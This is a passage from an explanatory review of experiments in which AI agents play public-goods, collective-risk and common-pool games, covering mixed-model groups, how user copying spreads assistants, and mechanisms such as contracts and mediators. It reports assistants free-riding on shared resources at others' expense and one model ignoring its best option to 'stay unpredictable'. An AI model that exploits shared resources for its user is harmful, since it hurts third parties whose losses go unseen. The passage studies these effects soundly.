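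The flexibility did not reliably lead to higher scores with unfamiliar partners. On a scale from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best, learners trained with varied partners scored 0.88 in the stag hunt, compared with 0.86 for those trained with selfish partners. In chicken they scored lower, at 0.70 compared with 0.75, partly because most of the unfamiliar partners were inclined to defect.

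In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner learned nothing new from varied partners and always defected. Each partner had settled on either cooperating or defecting, whatever the learner did. Defecting earned the learner 5 instead of 3 against the cooperators and 1 instead of 0 against the defectors. It would have had a reason to cooperate only if some partners' cooperation had depended on its own.

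## AI agents facing a shared disaster threshold

In the linear game, each missing contribution lowers the group's total by the same amount. Other shared goods fail all at once when total contributions fall below a threshold. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues modelled such a good with the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six people start with €40 each and play ten rounds. Each round, they each put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they all keep the money they have not contributed. If it falls short, they all lose that money with probability p.

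An equal share of the target is €20. If everyone gives €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each keeps €40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth €20 on average when the risk p is 50%. Players who care about their average payoff should want to reach the target only if the risk is above 50%.

Contributing can also be in a player's own interest, which it never is in the linear game when r is below g. Suppose the risk is 90% and the fund is going to reach exactly €120. A player who gives nothing instead of €20 makes the group miss the target and keeps €4 on average instead of €20, so this outcome is stable. Nobody contributing is also stable, because one player can add at most €40 and can't reach the target alone.

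*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups of people missed the target. About half the groups reached it when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Keeping everything pays more at a risk of 10%, so the failures there were not mistakes in themselves.

### Contributions that ignore the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to five AI models of the kind a company might use to run many agents. Six copies of the same model played together, with ten games at each of eleven levels of risk. The agents saw everyone's past contributions but could not talk.

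| Average contribution per agent | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Groups that reached the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% |

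Four models gave about the same amount at every positive risk, and three of them gave that amount even when there was no risk. Caution cannot explain giving at zero risk, though a very cautious player might give 20 units to remove a 10% risk of losing everything. When the instructions said that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk but still gave about 20 units at 10% risk. Under these instructions, only GPT-5.6 gave much more at high risk (20.1 units) than at low risk (7.7 units).

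The models answered direct questions about the game better than they played it. In separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 were usually right about whether reaching the target or keeping everything paid more. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did.

Qwen3 agents lost money by giving too little, and Grok agents by giving too much. Qwen3 agents gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and almost always gave nothing in the last, so most of their groups stopped at 108 units, short of the 120-unit threshold. Grok groups reached the threshold in about the seventh round, and each agent then gave another 13 units for no benefit.

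GPT-5.6 groups had a problem because their agents were alike. An agent skipped the last round 53% of the time if the others could reach the target without it by giving 2 units each, but only 2% of the time if its contribution was essential. Skipping when the others can reach the target is sensible for one agent, but six copies can all count on each other to give. Suppose the fund stands at 110 before the last round, so at least five of the six agents have to give 2 units. If each does so with a probability of one half and otherwise gives nothing, the group succeeds only 11% of the time. GPT-5.6 groups that were ahead of schedule reached the target in 27% of games, compared with 92% for those exactly on schedule.

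### Best responses to fixed partners

Huynh and colleagues also grouped one AI agent with five fixed-rule programs. They found the agent's best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of its ten moves. The agent should give nothing if the programs always give 0, because the target is out of reach, or if they always give 4, because the group reaches it without the agent. If they always give 2, the agent should give nothing when the risk is below 50% and a total of exactly 20 when it is above.

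| Agent's average contribution | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0 | 0 or 20 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

A fourth set of partners, which copied the group's average, brought the experiment to 1,000 games. The agents played optimally in 186 of them, each time by giving exactly 20. No agent gave zero in any game. Some of this giving was reasonable, because the agents did not know that their partners were following a script and may have contributed early on to see how they would react. Contributions made once the outcome was certain, usually after the sixth round, are harder to justify. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 mostly stopped at that point. When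 their partners gave nothing, Qwen3 and Grok each gave another 11 or 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach.

The paper's title is a little too strong, because every model except Grok adapted to its partners. The kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the other four models' contributions, while the risk explained almost none. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 gave the most when the others gave their fair share, and less when the others gave nothing or too much. Some of the students in Zurich followed a similar hump-shaped pattern. This pattern makes more sense in a threshold game, where a contribution matters only if the group is close to the target.

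### Who made up for whom

Huynh and colleagues mixed every pair of models in every proportion, at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, for a total of 1,500 games. The effect of mixing should again be measured against the average of the two models' single-model groups.

| Models in the group | Mixed groups that reached the target | Average of the two models' own groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Grok | 93% | 50% |
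| Claude and Qwen3 | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 and Grok | 95% | 89% |
| Gemini and GPT-5.6 | 91% | 89% |
| Any two of Claude, Gemini and Grok | 99–100% | 100% |
| Claude and GPT-5.6 | 73% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 and Qwen3 | 10% | 39% |
| Gemini and Qwen3 | 9% | 50% |

Mixing models raised the success rate by 43 percentage points for one pair and lowered it by 41 for another. Such differences largely cancel out in the totals, where 74% of the mixed groups reached the target, compared with an average of 76% for single-model groups.

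Mixing models helped most when one model's excess contributions made up for another's shortfall. Groups of one Grok agent and five Qwen3 agents reached the target in 25 of 30 games. Averaged over the three risk levels, the Grok agent in these groups earned about 12 units and each Qwen3 agent about 18. Grok contributes a lot whatever its partners do, so this was not a deliberate rescue. The Grok agent was also no worse off than in all-Grok groups, where all six agents contribute more than needed. Both models earned more together than in groups of their own. At a risk of 90%, agents earned an average of about 12 units in groups that mixed the two, compared with 2.2 in all-Qwen3 groups and 2.6 in all-Grok groups.

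Gemini agents gave exactly their share, which works perfectly in a group of Gemini copies but does not make up for a partner who gives less. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. At 90% risk, this one partner cut each Gemini agent's earnings from 20 units to about 9, and the Qwen3 agent earned only slightly more than they did. Five Claude agents, which tend to give about one unit more than their share, reached the target with the same partner in all 30 games, and their earnings hardly changed.

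Replacing one of six GPT-5.6 agents with a more generous Claude agent lowered the group's success rate from 78% to 53%. This was probably because Claude's extra units put the group ahead of schedule, and each GPT-5.6 agent then left the last contribution to another agent.

Agents also free-rode on generous partners. Beside five Grok agents, a GPT-5.6 agent gave only 10.5 units, a Gemini agent 14.6 and a Claude agent 16.1. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, had predicted something similar for people working alongside artificial agents. In their model, people copy whoever earns more, while the artificial agents contribute with a fixed probability. When the risk is high, people contribute much less if the artificial agents are cooperative, and more if they are not. Terrucha and colleagues add that a mixed team can look better or worse depending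 on whether the artificial agents replace people or join them, because that determines which all-human team is the fair comparison.

Unless the loss is certain, an agent that gives less than the others in its group always earns more than they do, even if this makes the whole group fail. This matters once users copy successful agents. Willis and colleagues found that such copying can drive larger groups to selfish outcomes in a similar threshold game.

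### Fixed roles and chance

A smaller example separates the effect of spread from that of composition. Five agents need at least three contributors to avoid a disaster. If each contributes with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the group succeeds 68% of the time:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If three agents always contribute and two never do, the average contribution rate is still 0.6, but the group always succeeds. The difference between agents helps because it removes the chance that too many of them skip the same round.

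It also changes what each agent has reason to do. Suppose five agents have 40 units each, contributing means giving up 20, and they face a 90% chance of losing everything unless at least three contribute. If the roles are known, each of the three contributors keeps 20 units by contributing and would expect only 4 by not contributing. If instead the other four each contribute with probability 0.6, an agent can expect 16.8 units by contributing and 21.1 by free-riding. Knowing the roles therefore makes contributing worthwhile for the three contributors, although the free-riders still end up with twice as much.

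The advantage depends on having the right number of contributors. If the group needed four, three steady contributors and two steady free-riders would always fail, while five agents that contributed at random would succeed 34% of the time. (With a target of five, everything would depend on the least willing agent, and with a target of one, on the most willing.)

If an organiser forms groups by drawing steady types at random from a population in which 60% are contributors, the number of contributors in a group varies just as it did when each agent decided by chance. The success rate is therefore 68% again, so the differences between agents do not benefit the population in a single round.

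Over several rounds, 68% of groups made up of steady types succeed every time and the other 32% fail every time. If agents decide afresh in each round, every group can expect to fail about a third of the time, and only 2% get through ten rounds without a failure. If groups can recover from their losses, the average loss is the same in both cases, but steady types concentrate the losses in 32% of the groups. If a single failure is final, steady types are much safer, even when nobody knows which type each agent is.

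Steady types also make the problem easier to fix. After one round, the organiser knows who contributes and can form groups with three contributors each, all of which succeed. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) found that groups of people could organise themselves in a similar way. Groups that were allowed to talk named exactly as many contributors as they needed and always reached the target. Groups that could not talk failed 35% of the time, and slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than necessary. Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that naming contributors works because each named person knows that the good depends on them. Talking may do less to change people's dispositions. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped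 cooperative players keep investing when their group fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free-riders.

An organiser who paired Grok with Qwen3 would need both to keep to their roles, but Huynh and colleagues found that how much each model contributed depended on the wording of the prompt. One rewording that left every rule unchanged cut Grok's average contribution from 35 units to 21, which would leave almost no surplus. Deleting two phrases that hinted at an equal split raised Qwen3's average from 18 to 35, and its groups then always reached the target.

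Giving agents different labels doesn't guarantee that they will divide the work. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of a model collect eight balls without exchanging messages. A ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it, so the copies had to choose different ones. At the least random setting, no team finished, even when one agent was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". Both agents kept choosing the same ball because the labels didn't specify which balls each should take. Yuan and colleagues then told agents to work out a division of the whole task and take the part that matched their label. Across all the scenarios in their benchmark, these teams succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's choices. Copies of one model may have an advantage with this method, since agents that reason differently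 can derive different divisions from the same labels.

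## AI assistants that users copy from one another

In the experiments so far, a researcher decided which agents would share a group, but outside the laboratory users choose their own assistants. Willis and colleagues simulated how such choices spread among 512 users, using three AI models and three games.

### From an instruction to a program

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each one read the rules of a game and an instruction to be either Collective or Selfish, then described a strategy in words. It then turned the description into a short program that decides in each round whether to contribute, usually based on how many others contributed before. Because a single word might have odd effects, Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "opportunistic" and "self-interested". They collected 512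 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. Programs take almost no compute to run, so hundreds of them can play together.

All three games last 20 rounds. In the public goods game, r is 2. In the threshold game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives up 1 each. In the common-pool game, each player takes either a normal or a double share of a stock that regrows. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes a normal share, but is permanently depleted if everyone takes a double share.

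Willis and colleagues tested the programs against every possible sequence of the others' choices in a group of four over seven rounds. In the public goods game, the Collective programs written by Claude and GPT contributed about two-thirds of the time, but Gemini's did so only 39% of the time. The Selfish programs contributed between 8% and 14% of the time.

### Two thousand generations of copying

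In each generation, the simulation puts users into random groups until everyone has played at least four games. It rescales each user's total payoff so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best that a single player could get. Each user then looks at one random user and copies that user's model and attitude with the probability given by the earlier formula for payoff-biased imitation at β = 1. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user copies only 73% of the time even when the gap is as large as possible, and users often copy somebody who did worse. Each user's model then has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so does their attitude. A user with a new model or attitude gets a new program, drawn from the matching set.

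The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 runs, with groups of four and of 64.

| Share of users (%) | Public goods, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Threshold, 4 | Threshold, 64 | Common pool, 4 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Collective | 13 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude, Selfish | 24 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 1 | 38 |
| Gemini, Collective | 17 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 43 | 5 |
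| Gemini, Selfish | 27 | 16 | 13 | 6 | 41 | 14 |
| GPT, Collective | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT, Selfish | 9 | 65 | 38 | 80 | 2 | 29 |
| All Collective | 40 | 11 | 18 | 9 | 56 | 19 |
| Welfare efficiency | 65 | 4 | 57 | 23 | 91 | 15 |

Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% is the highest. In the public goods game, each contribution adds 1 to the total, so efficiency equals the share of decisions in which agents contributed. They contributed in 65% of decisions in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64.

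The 23% score in the threshold game is no better a result than the 4%. The worst outcome in that game is for 31 of 64 players to contribute and still miss the threshold, so a group in which nobody contributes scores 24%. Large groups almost never reached the threshold.

### Why groups of four kept contributing

The labels describe what users asked for, which can differ from what the programs do. In groups of four, Collective assistants made up 40% of the population. Even if the Collective assistants had contributed every time, the Selfish ones must have contributed in about 40% of their decisions to bring the overall rate to 65%. In groups of 64, even the Collective assistants contributed less than half the time.

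In large groups, 11% of users stayed with the Collective attitude. If Collective assistants always contributed, copying would shrink their share by about 16% per generation, and random changes of attitude would hold it at about 1.5%. Most of them must therefore have stopped contributing when the others did, so users lost little by keeping the attitude.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If the occasional all-Collective group of four earns much more than other groups, other users copy its members. However, one of their checks makes luck in the draw a less likely cause. When users played 16 games per generation instead of four, an occasional lucky group should have mattered much less, but efficiency hardly changed (63% and 4%).

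Repeated play offers another explanation. The program closest to the average of Gemini's Collective programs starts by contributing and continues as long as the number of other contributors is at least half the group size, which is two in a group of four. Suppose two such programs play with one permanent free-rider and a fourth agent. If the fourth agent always contributes, both programs keep contributing and it earns 1.5 per round, or 30 in total. If it never contributes, cooperation breaks down after the first round, the two programs only occasionally try to restart it, and the fourth agent earns about 27, so contributing is in its own interest. In a group of 64, the same program needs 32 other contributors, so one agent's choice rarely decides whether the rest continue.

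Large groups also face a stronger dilemma. Because r stays at 2, each unit contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, if one of four players takes a double share while the others hold back, the stock falls to 84% of its full size by the next round, and the greedy player also shares the loss. With 64 players, the stock stays above 99%.

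To separate group size from the strength of the dilemma, a researcher could raise r to 32 in the groups of 64, which restores the return of 0.5. The existing programs would still run, since they take r and the group size as inputs, but some compute their thresholds from r. Gemini's typical Collective program would then keep contributing even if only two of the other 63 players did, so the change would make some decision rules more tolerant as well as weakening the dilemma.

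### Whether diversity did the harm

The effective number that Guo and colleagues used for river cleaners (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares) also gives a rough measure of how varied these populations were. With six types, it ranges from 1, if everyone uses the same type, to 6, if all types are equally common.

| Game and group size | Effective number, from average shares | Estimate for a single run | Welfare efficiency |
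|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 65% |
| Public goods, 64 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4% |
| Threshold, 4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 57% |
| Threshold, 64 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Common pool, 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 91% |
| Common pool, 64 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 15% |

The first column of numbers exaggerates diversity because it uses shares averaged over 100 runs. If everyone used Claude in half the runs and GPT in the other half, the averages would show two types, although each run had only one. The next column corrects for this using the standard errors that Willis and colleagues report. With 100 runs, the standard deviation between runs is ten times the standard error, and the correction adds the squared standard deviations to the squared shares. The corrected estimates are rough because the published errors are rounded to whole percentage points, but the order within each game stays the same.

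The more varied population did better in the public goods and threshold games but worse in the common-pool game. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of diversity, because group size also changes the dilemma.

Willis and colleagues also varied β, which determines how strongly payoffs influence copying. This comparison is cleaner because the group size stayed at four and the rules did not change.

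| β | Public goods: effective number | Collective share | Efficiency | Common pool: effective number | Collective share | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 53% | 71% | 4.6 | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40% | 65% | 2.8 | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 18% | 49% | 1.3 | 12% | 94% |

Stronger selection made both populations less varied, but efficiency fell in the public goods game and rose in the common-pool game. The mix of assistants explains this better than the diversity does. In the public goods game, users moved to the Selfish programs of Claude and Gemini, which contribute less than Collective ones. In the common-pool game, nearly all moved to Gemini, whose programs keep the stock healthy in groups of four whatever their attitude. At β = 4, 87% of users had a Selfish Gemini assistant, and this population came closest to the best possible total. *The Role of Social Learning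 and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gives another reason not to trust labels such as "Selfish". In its simulations of a shared resource, societies of smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, and altruistic ones sometimes harvested so little that they starved.

The range of assistants on offer may have done some harm in the large public goods groups. Users could choose among six types, and Selfish GPT assistants took over. When Willis and colleagues tested each model only with its own copies, groups of Selfish GPT programs contributed almost nothing, while groups of Selfish Gemini programs still did fairly well. Users might have ended up better off if Selfish GPT had not been an option. Salahshour's claim also concerns what can spread, but here the harm would come from one particular type, and adding a seventh type that could resist free-riders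 might help. Since the simulation code is public, a researcher could test this by rerunning it with one type left out at a time.

### Whom users compare themselves with

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a user may copy anyone in the population. Huynh and colleagues studied the effect of narrowing that choice. They used the payoffs from their mixed groups in the six-player disaster game to calculate which of the five models would become most common if agents copied those with higher payoffs.

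When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3, because whoever gives least in a group earns most. At a risk of 90%, the models favoured by copying would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random.

In a population of 30, agents could also compare themselves with members of other groups. Copying then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gives exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk, and this change already appeared with seven or eight agents. Qwen3 still won at low risk. These results are somewhat fragile, since the winners changed when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models. Copying depended much more on payoffs in the disaster game than in Willis and colleagues' study, because Huynh and colleagues applied their β of 1 to single units of money out of 40, while Willis and colleagues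 applied theirs to the whole range of payoffs.

Comparing across groups helps only if the groups differ. When the overall Collective share is 40%, the share within random groups has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for groups of four, but only 6 points for groups of 64. Users in large groups therefore have few unusually cooperative groups to learn from, even if they can see everyone's payoffs.

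The outcome also depends on whether users copy individuals or whole groups. In the linear game described at the beginning, a group of five earns 6 with three contributors and 4 with two, but free-riders earn more than contributors in both groups. Someone who copies the highest-earning individual therefore copies a free-rider, whereas an organisation that copies the whole setup of the more successful group gets more contributors. According to Huynh and colleagues' summary of *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and colleagues, 2026), prompts that evolved under individual selection collapsed into defection, while selection between groups kept them prosocial.

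### When the prompts themselves evolve

Users in Willis and colleagues' simulation choose from a fixed set of options, but in other simulations the text that guides an agent changes between generations. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up resources so that another receives more. The half with the most resources survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. Vallinder and Hughes regard the process as an idealised model of companies releasing successive versions of an AI model.

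If a model tends to make strategies friendlier whenever it rewrites them, cooperation will rise over generations even without selection for higher payoffs. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem because their random changes favour neither attitude, so without selection half the users would be Collective on average.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this bias directly in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions), answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged them 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced. The program replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were rewritten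 from a successful agent's prompt. In a neutral version without payments, the program removed two random agents each round and based their replacements' prompts on those of randomly chosen agents.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with surviving descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
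| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no memory, so they could not have planned these results. Accuracy rose even in the neutral version, by 29 points, about half the rise in the market with fines. This was apparently because rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, though with only ten runs it could also be chance. The collapse under the token charge is much better evidence of selection, since it went against the tendency towards more elaborate prompts.

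The market that charged for tokens put no price on accuracy, which fell because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Users who choose assistants for speed or low cost may likewise be selecting, without intending to, for more or less restraint towards other people's assistants. The direction depends on how restraint is related to speed and cost in a given model, which researchers would have to measure.

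The last column also shows how quickly copying reduces variety. Even random replacement eliminated two-thirds of the founding prompts, so a loss of variety alone is not evidence that some prompts were better than others.

Cooperation does not always decline under selection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that it persisted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents with evolving prompts, although its stability depended heavily on the network connecting them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models' cooperative bias survived selection in a population of 12. It notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues and suggests the copying process or population size as possible reasons. The number of players in each game seems a more likely reason. Both simulations in which cooperation survived used the two-player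 prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can respond directly to its partner's free-riding. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 users, and their results depended strongly on how many users shared a game.

### How this differs from biological evolution

Users in Willis and colleagues' study copy an assistant's model and attitude, but not its program. If one assistant does well because of an unusually clever program, anyone who copies it will probably get a different program. Selection can therefore sort the six types by their average results but, unlike in Salahshour's model, it cannot improve a rule step by step. Copying an attitude is also an unreliable way to copy behaviour. In the common-pool game, the programs that all three models wrote for the word "collective" were closer to their Selfish programs than to the ones they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

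This weakens the analogy with evolution, but real users may copy more than the simulated ones do. They can share a whole prompt, including improvements they made after months of use. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out in its account of work on evolvable AI that such systems can inherit acquired traits and don't have to rely on useful random mutations. Sharing whole prompts would bring back the gradual refinement that the simulation leaves out, and could make it faster than in biology.

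Developers weaken the analogy more, because a company can update a model for all its users at once, while no breeder can change every living dog overnight. In the large public goods groups, 73% of users had a GPT assistant. If its developer made all of these assistants contribute reliably, contributions would jump from 4% to at least 73% without any user copying another. Contributions might then fall again, since users could earn more by switching to another company's free-riding model, and a developer that expects this has a reason not to make the change. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching, both of which would let a developer make the change and lose fewer users.

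In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond to the argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and power-hungry by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue that evolution tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody controls their reproduction, but that humans have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, whether the systems become selfish depends on what those people want.

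That is reassuring about assistants that might turn against their own users, but much less so about shared resources. The payoffs in Willis and colleagues' games go to the users, and the assistants need no desire to survive or spread. An assistant that takes as much as it can from a shared service may simply be obeying its user. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention dogs bred to be vicious towards anyone but their guardian, and accept that market competition can produce results that no participant intended. The analogy with evolution works well here, because users reward an assistant for what it earns them, while most of the harm falls on people whose payoffs they never see.

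People can also inspect an assistant before they copy it, a step natural selection lacks. Willis and colleagues' programs are short enough for a developer to read, test and reject. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Free-riding in a large group, by contrast, is ordinary behaviour that appears in almost every game. A developer can find it by running many copies together, but a test of one assistant, or even four, could easily miss it. Gemini's Collective programs did well in the common-pool game in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible welfare, even with no Selfish programs present.

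Inspection also helps only if somebody acts on the result. A user who learns that an assistant free-rides may like it more for that reason, so the developer or whoever runs the shared resource would have to reject it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for when an AI deployment has become able to evolve. For assistants, an operator could start by recording how often users switch to setups that earn more, and whether those setups contribute less than the ones they replace.

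## Contracts, mediators and repeated play among different AI models

An operator can also deter free-riding without judging assistants one by one, by changing the rules so that cooperating is in each assistant's interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of doing this with six AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model played with every other model and with copies of itself, under instructions to maximise its own total points.

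The models played four social dilemmas. One was a public goods game with three players and r = 1.5, so a contributor got back half of each unit contributed. The others were a prisoner's dilemma, a pricing game in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other (the traveller's dilemma), and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. When the models played a single round under the ordinary rules, all except GPT-4o chose the selfish action almost every time.

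### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In the repeated game, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Suppose the three players in the public goods game all contribute until somebody free-rides, and then never contribute again. A player who keeps contributing earns 0.5 per round, or an average of 2.5 per game, while one who free-rides in the first round earns 1 and then nothing. With these payoffs, contributing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

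In the reputation setting, agents change partners every round but can see how their new partners have behaved. If an agent free-rides in one round, its later partners may refuse to contribute. But an agent that refuses to contribute because its partner is a known free-rider ends up with a record that looks just like a free-rider's. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a simple version, which showed agents only what their partners had done in recent rounds, and a fuller version, which also showed how those partners' previous partners had behaved.

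A mediator is a program that makes decisions for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. It might contribute for all three players if they all delegate, and otherwise contribute for none of them. If the other two delegate, a player earns 0.5 by delegating and at most 0 by not delegating.

A contract sets payments between players based on what each one does. In this game, a player who contributes loses a net 0.5. If the contract makes each player pay 0.3 to every other player who contributes, a contributor receives 0.6 from the other two, so contributing gains a player 0.1 whatever the others do. When everyone contributes, the payments cancel out.

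The agents themselves wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts. Each agent made a proposal, the group voted, and each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under all four mechanisms. For repetition and reputation, further rounds must be likely enough, and the full proof for reputation needs the fuller version. But universal free-riding also remains an equilibrium, because nobody gains by contributing when everyone else always free-rides, by being the only one to delegate, or by accepting a contract that the others reject. The proof shows only that cooperation is possible, so tests were needed to find out whether different models would reach it.

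### Results in an even mix of models

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. In these games, this measure is the same as welfare efficiency. The "after selection" columns show the average payoffs once models that earn more have become more common.

| | All four games: even mix | After selection | Public goods game: even mix | After selection |
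|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.000 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 0.332 | 0.994 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.321 | – | 0.172 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.227 | – | 0.102 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 0.474 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.996 |

In the even mix, contracts worked best, and by a wide margin in the public goods game. Mediation did worse mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". A three-player group is also more likely than a pair to include GPT-4o or Qwen.

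Of the four, reputation is the closest to the situation of assistants that keep meeting strangers, and it did badly. In the public goods game, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode in at least half of their first rounds, before anyone had a record. Models then free-rode 80% to 100% of the time with partners who had just free-ridden. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

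Raising the chance of another round didn't help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple version of reputation, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as that chance rose from 70% to 90%, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

A high average can also hide large differences between users. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen agents gained 0.78 each on average, while Claude agents lost 0.15 and would have done better if nobody had contributed. If everyone had contributed without side payments, each agent would have gained 0.5. The Claude agents' result varied a lot between repeats, so it may come from a few very bad contracts, but it shows that a contract can raise the total at one user's expense.

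### What selection changed

For the "after selection" columns, Tewolde and colleagues started from equal shares of the six models and ran the replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. The models did not learn during this calculation, which only reweighted the recorded match-ups. The rise from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition therefore comes entirely from changes in which models play and which opponents they face.

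This both lowers diversity and improves the composition, but GPT-4o's results help to separate the two effects. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, other models exploited it, and selection removed it. Under mediation, it earned the least because it often failed to delegate, and its share shrank again. Its decline lowered cooperation without a mechanism and raised it under mediation, so the loss of diversity can't have determined the direction of the change.

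Several different models could survive selection and still cooperate. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, selection drove out GPT-4o, Qwen and the reasoning version of Gemini, but the other three models remained and nearly always contributed. Tewolde and colleagues plot the payoffs of every match-up, so a researcher could compare mixed groups with groups of copies without running new games.

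Selection among users had the opposite effect in Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had no contracts or mediators. It is too early to conclude that mechanisms like these would reverse that result, because Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, in groups of two or three, and regard only their aggregated results as strong evidence.

No new variants could enter the population either, which matters most for repeated play. When everyone cooperates, an agent that always contributes earns as much as one that stops when others free-ride. Users could drift towards agents that always contribute without noticing any difference, and a new free-riding variant could then spread. A contract avoids this weakness if it makes contributing the better choice whatever others do and everyone keeps accepting it.

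### Paying to punish free-riders

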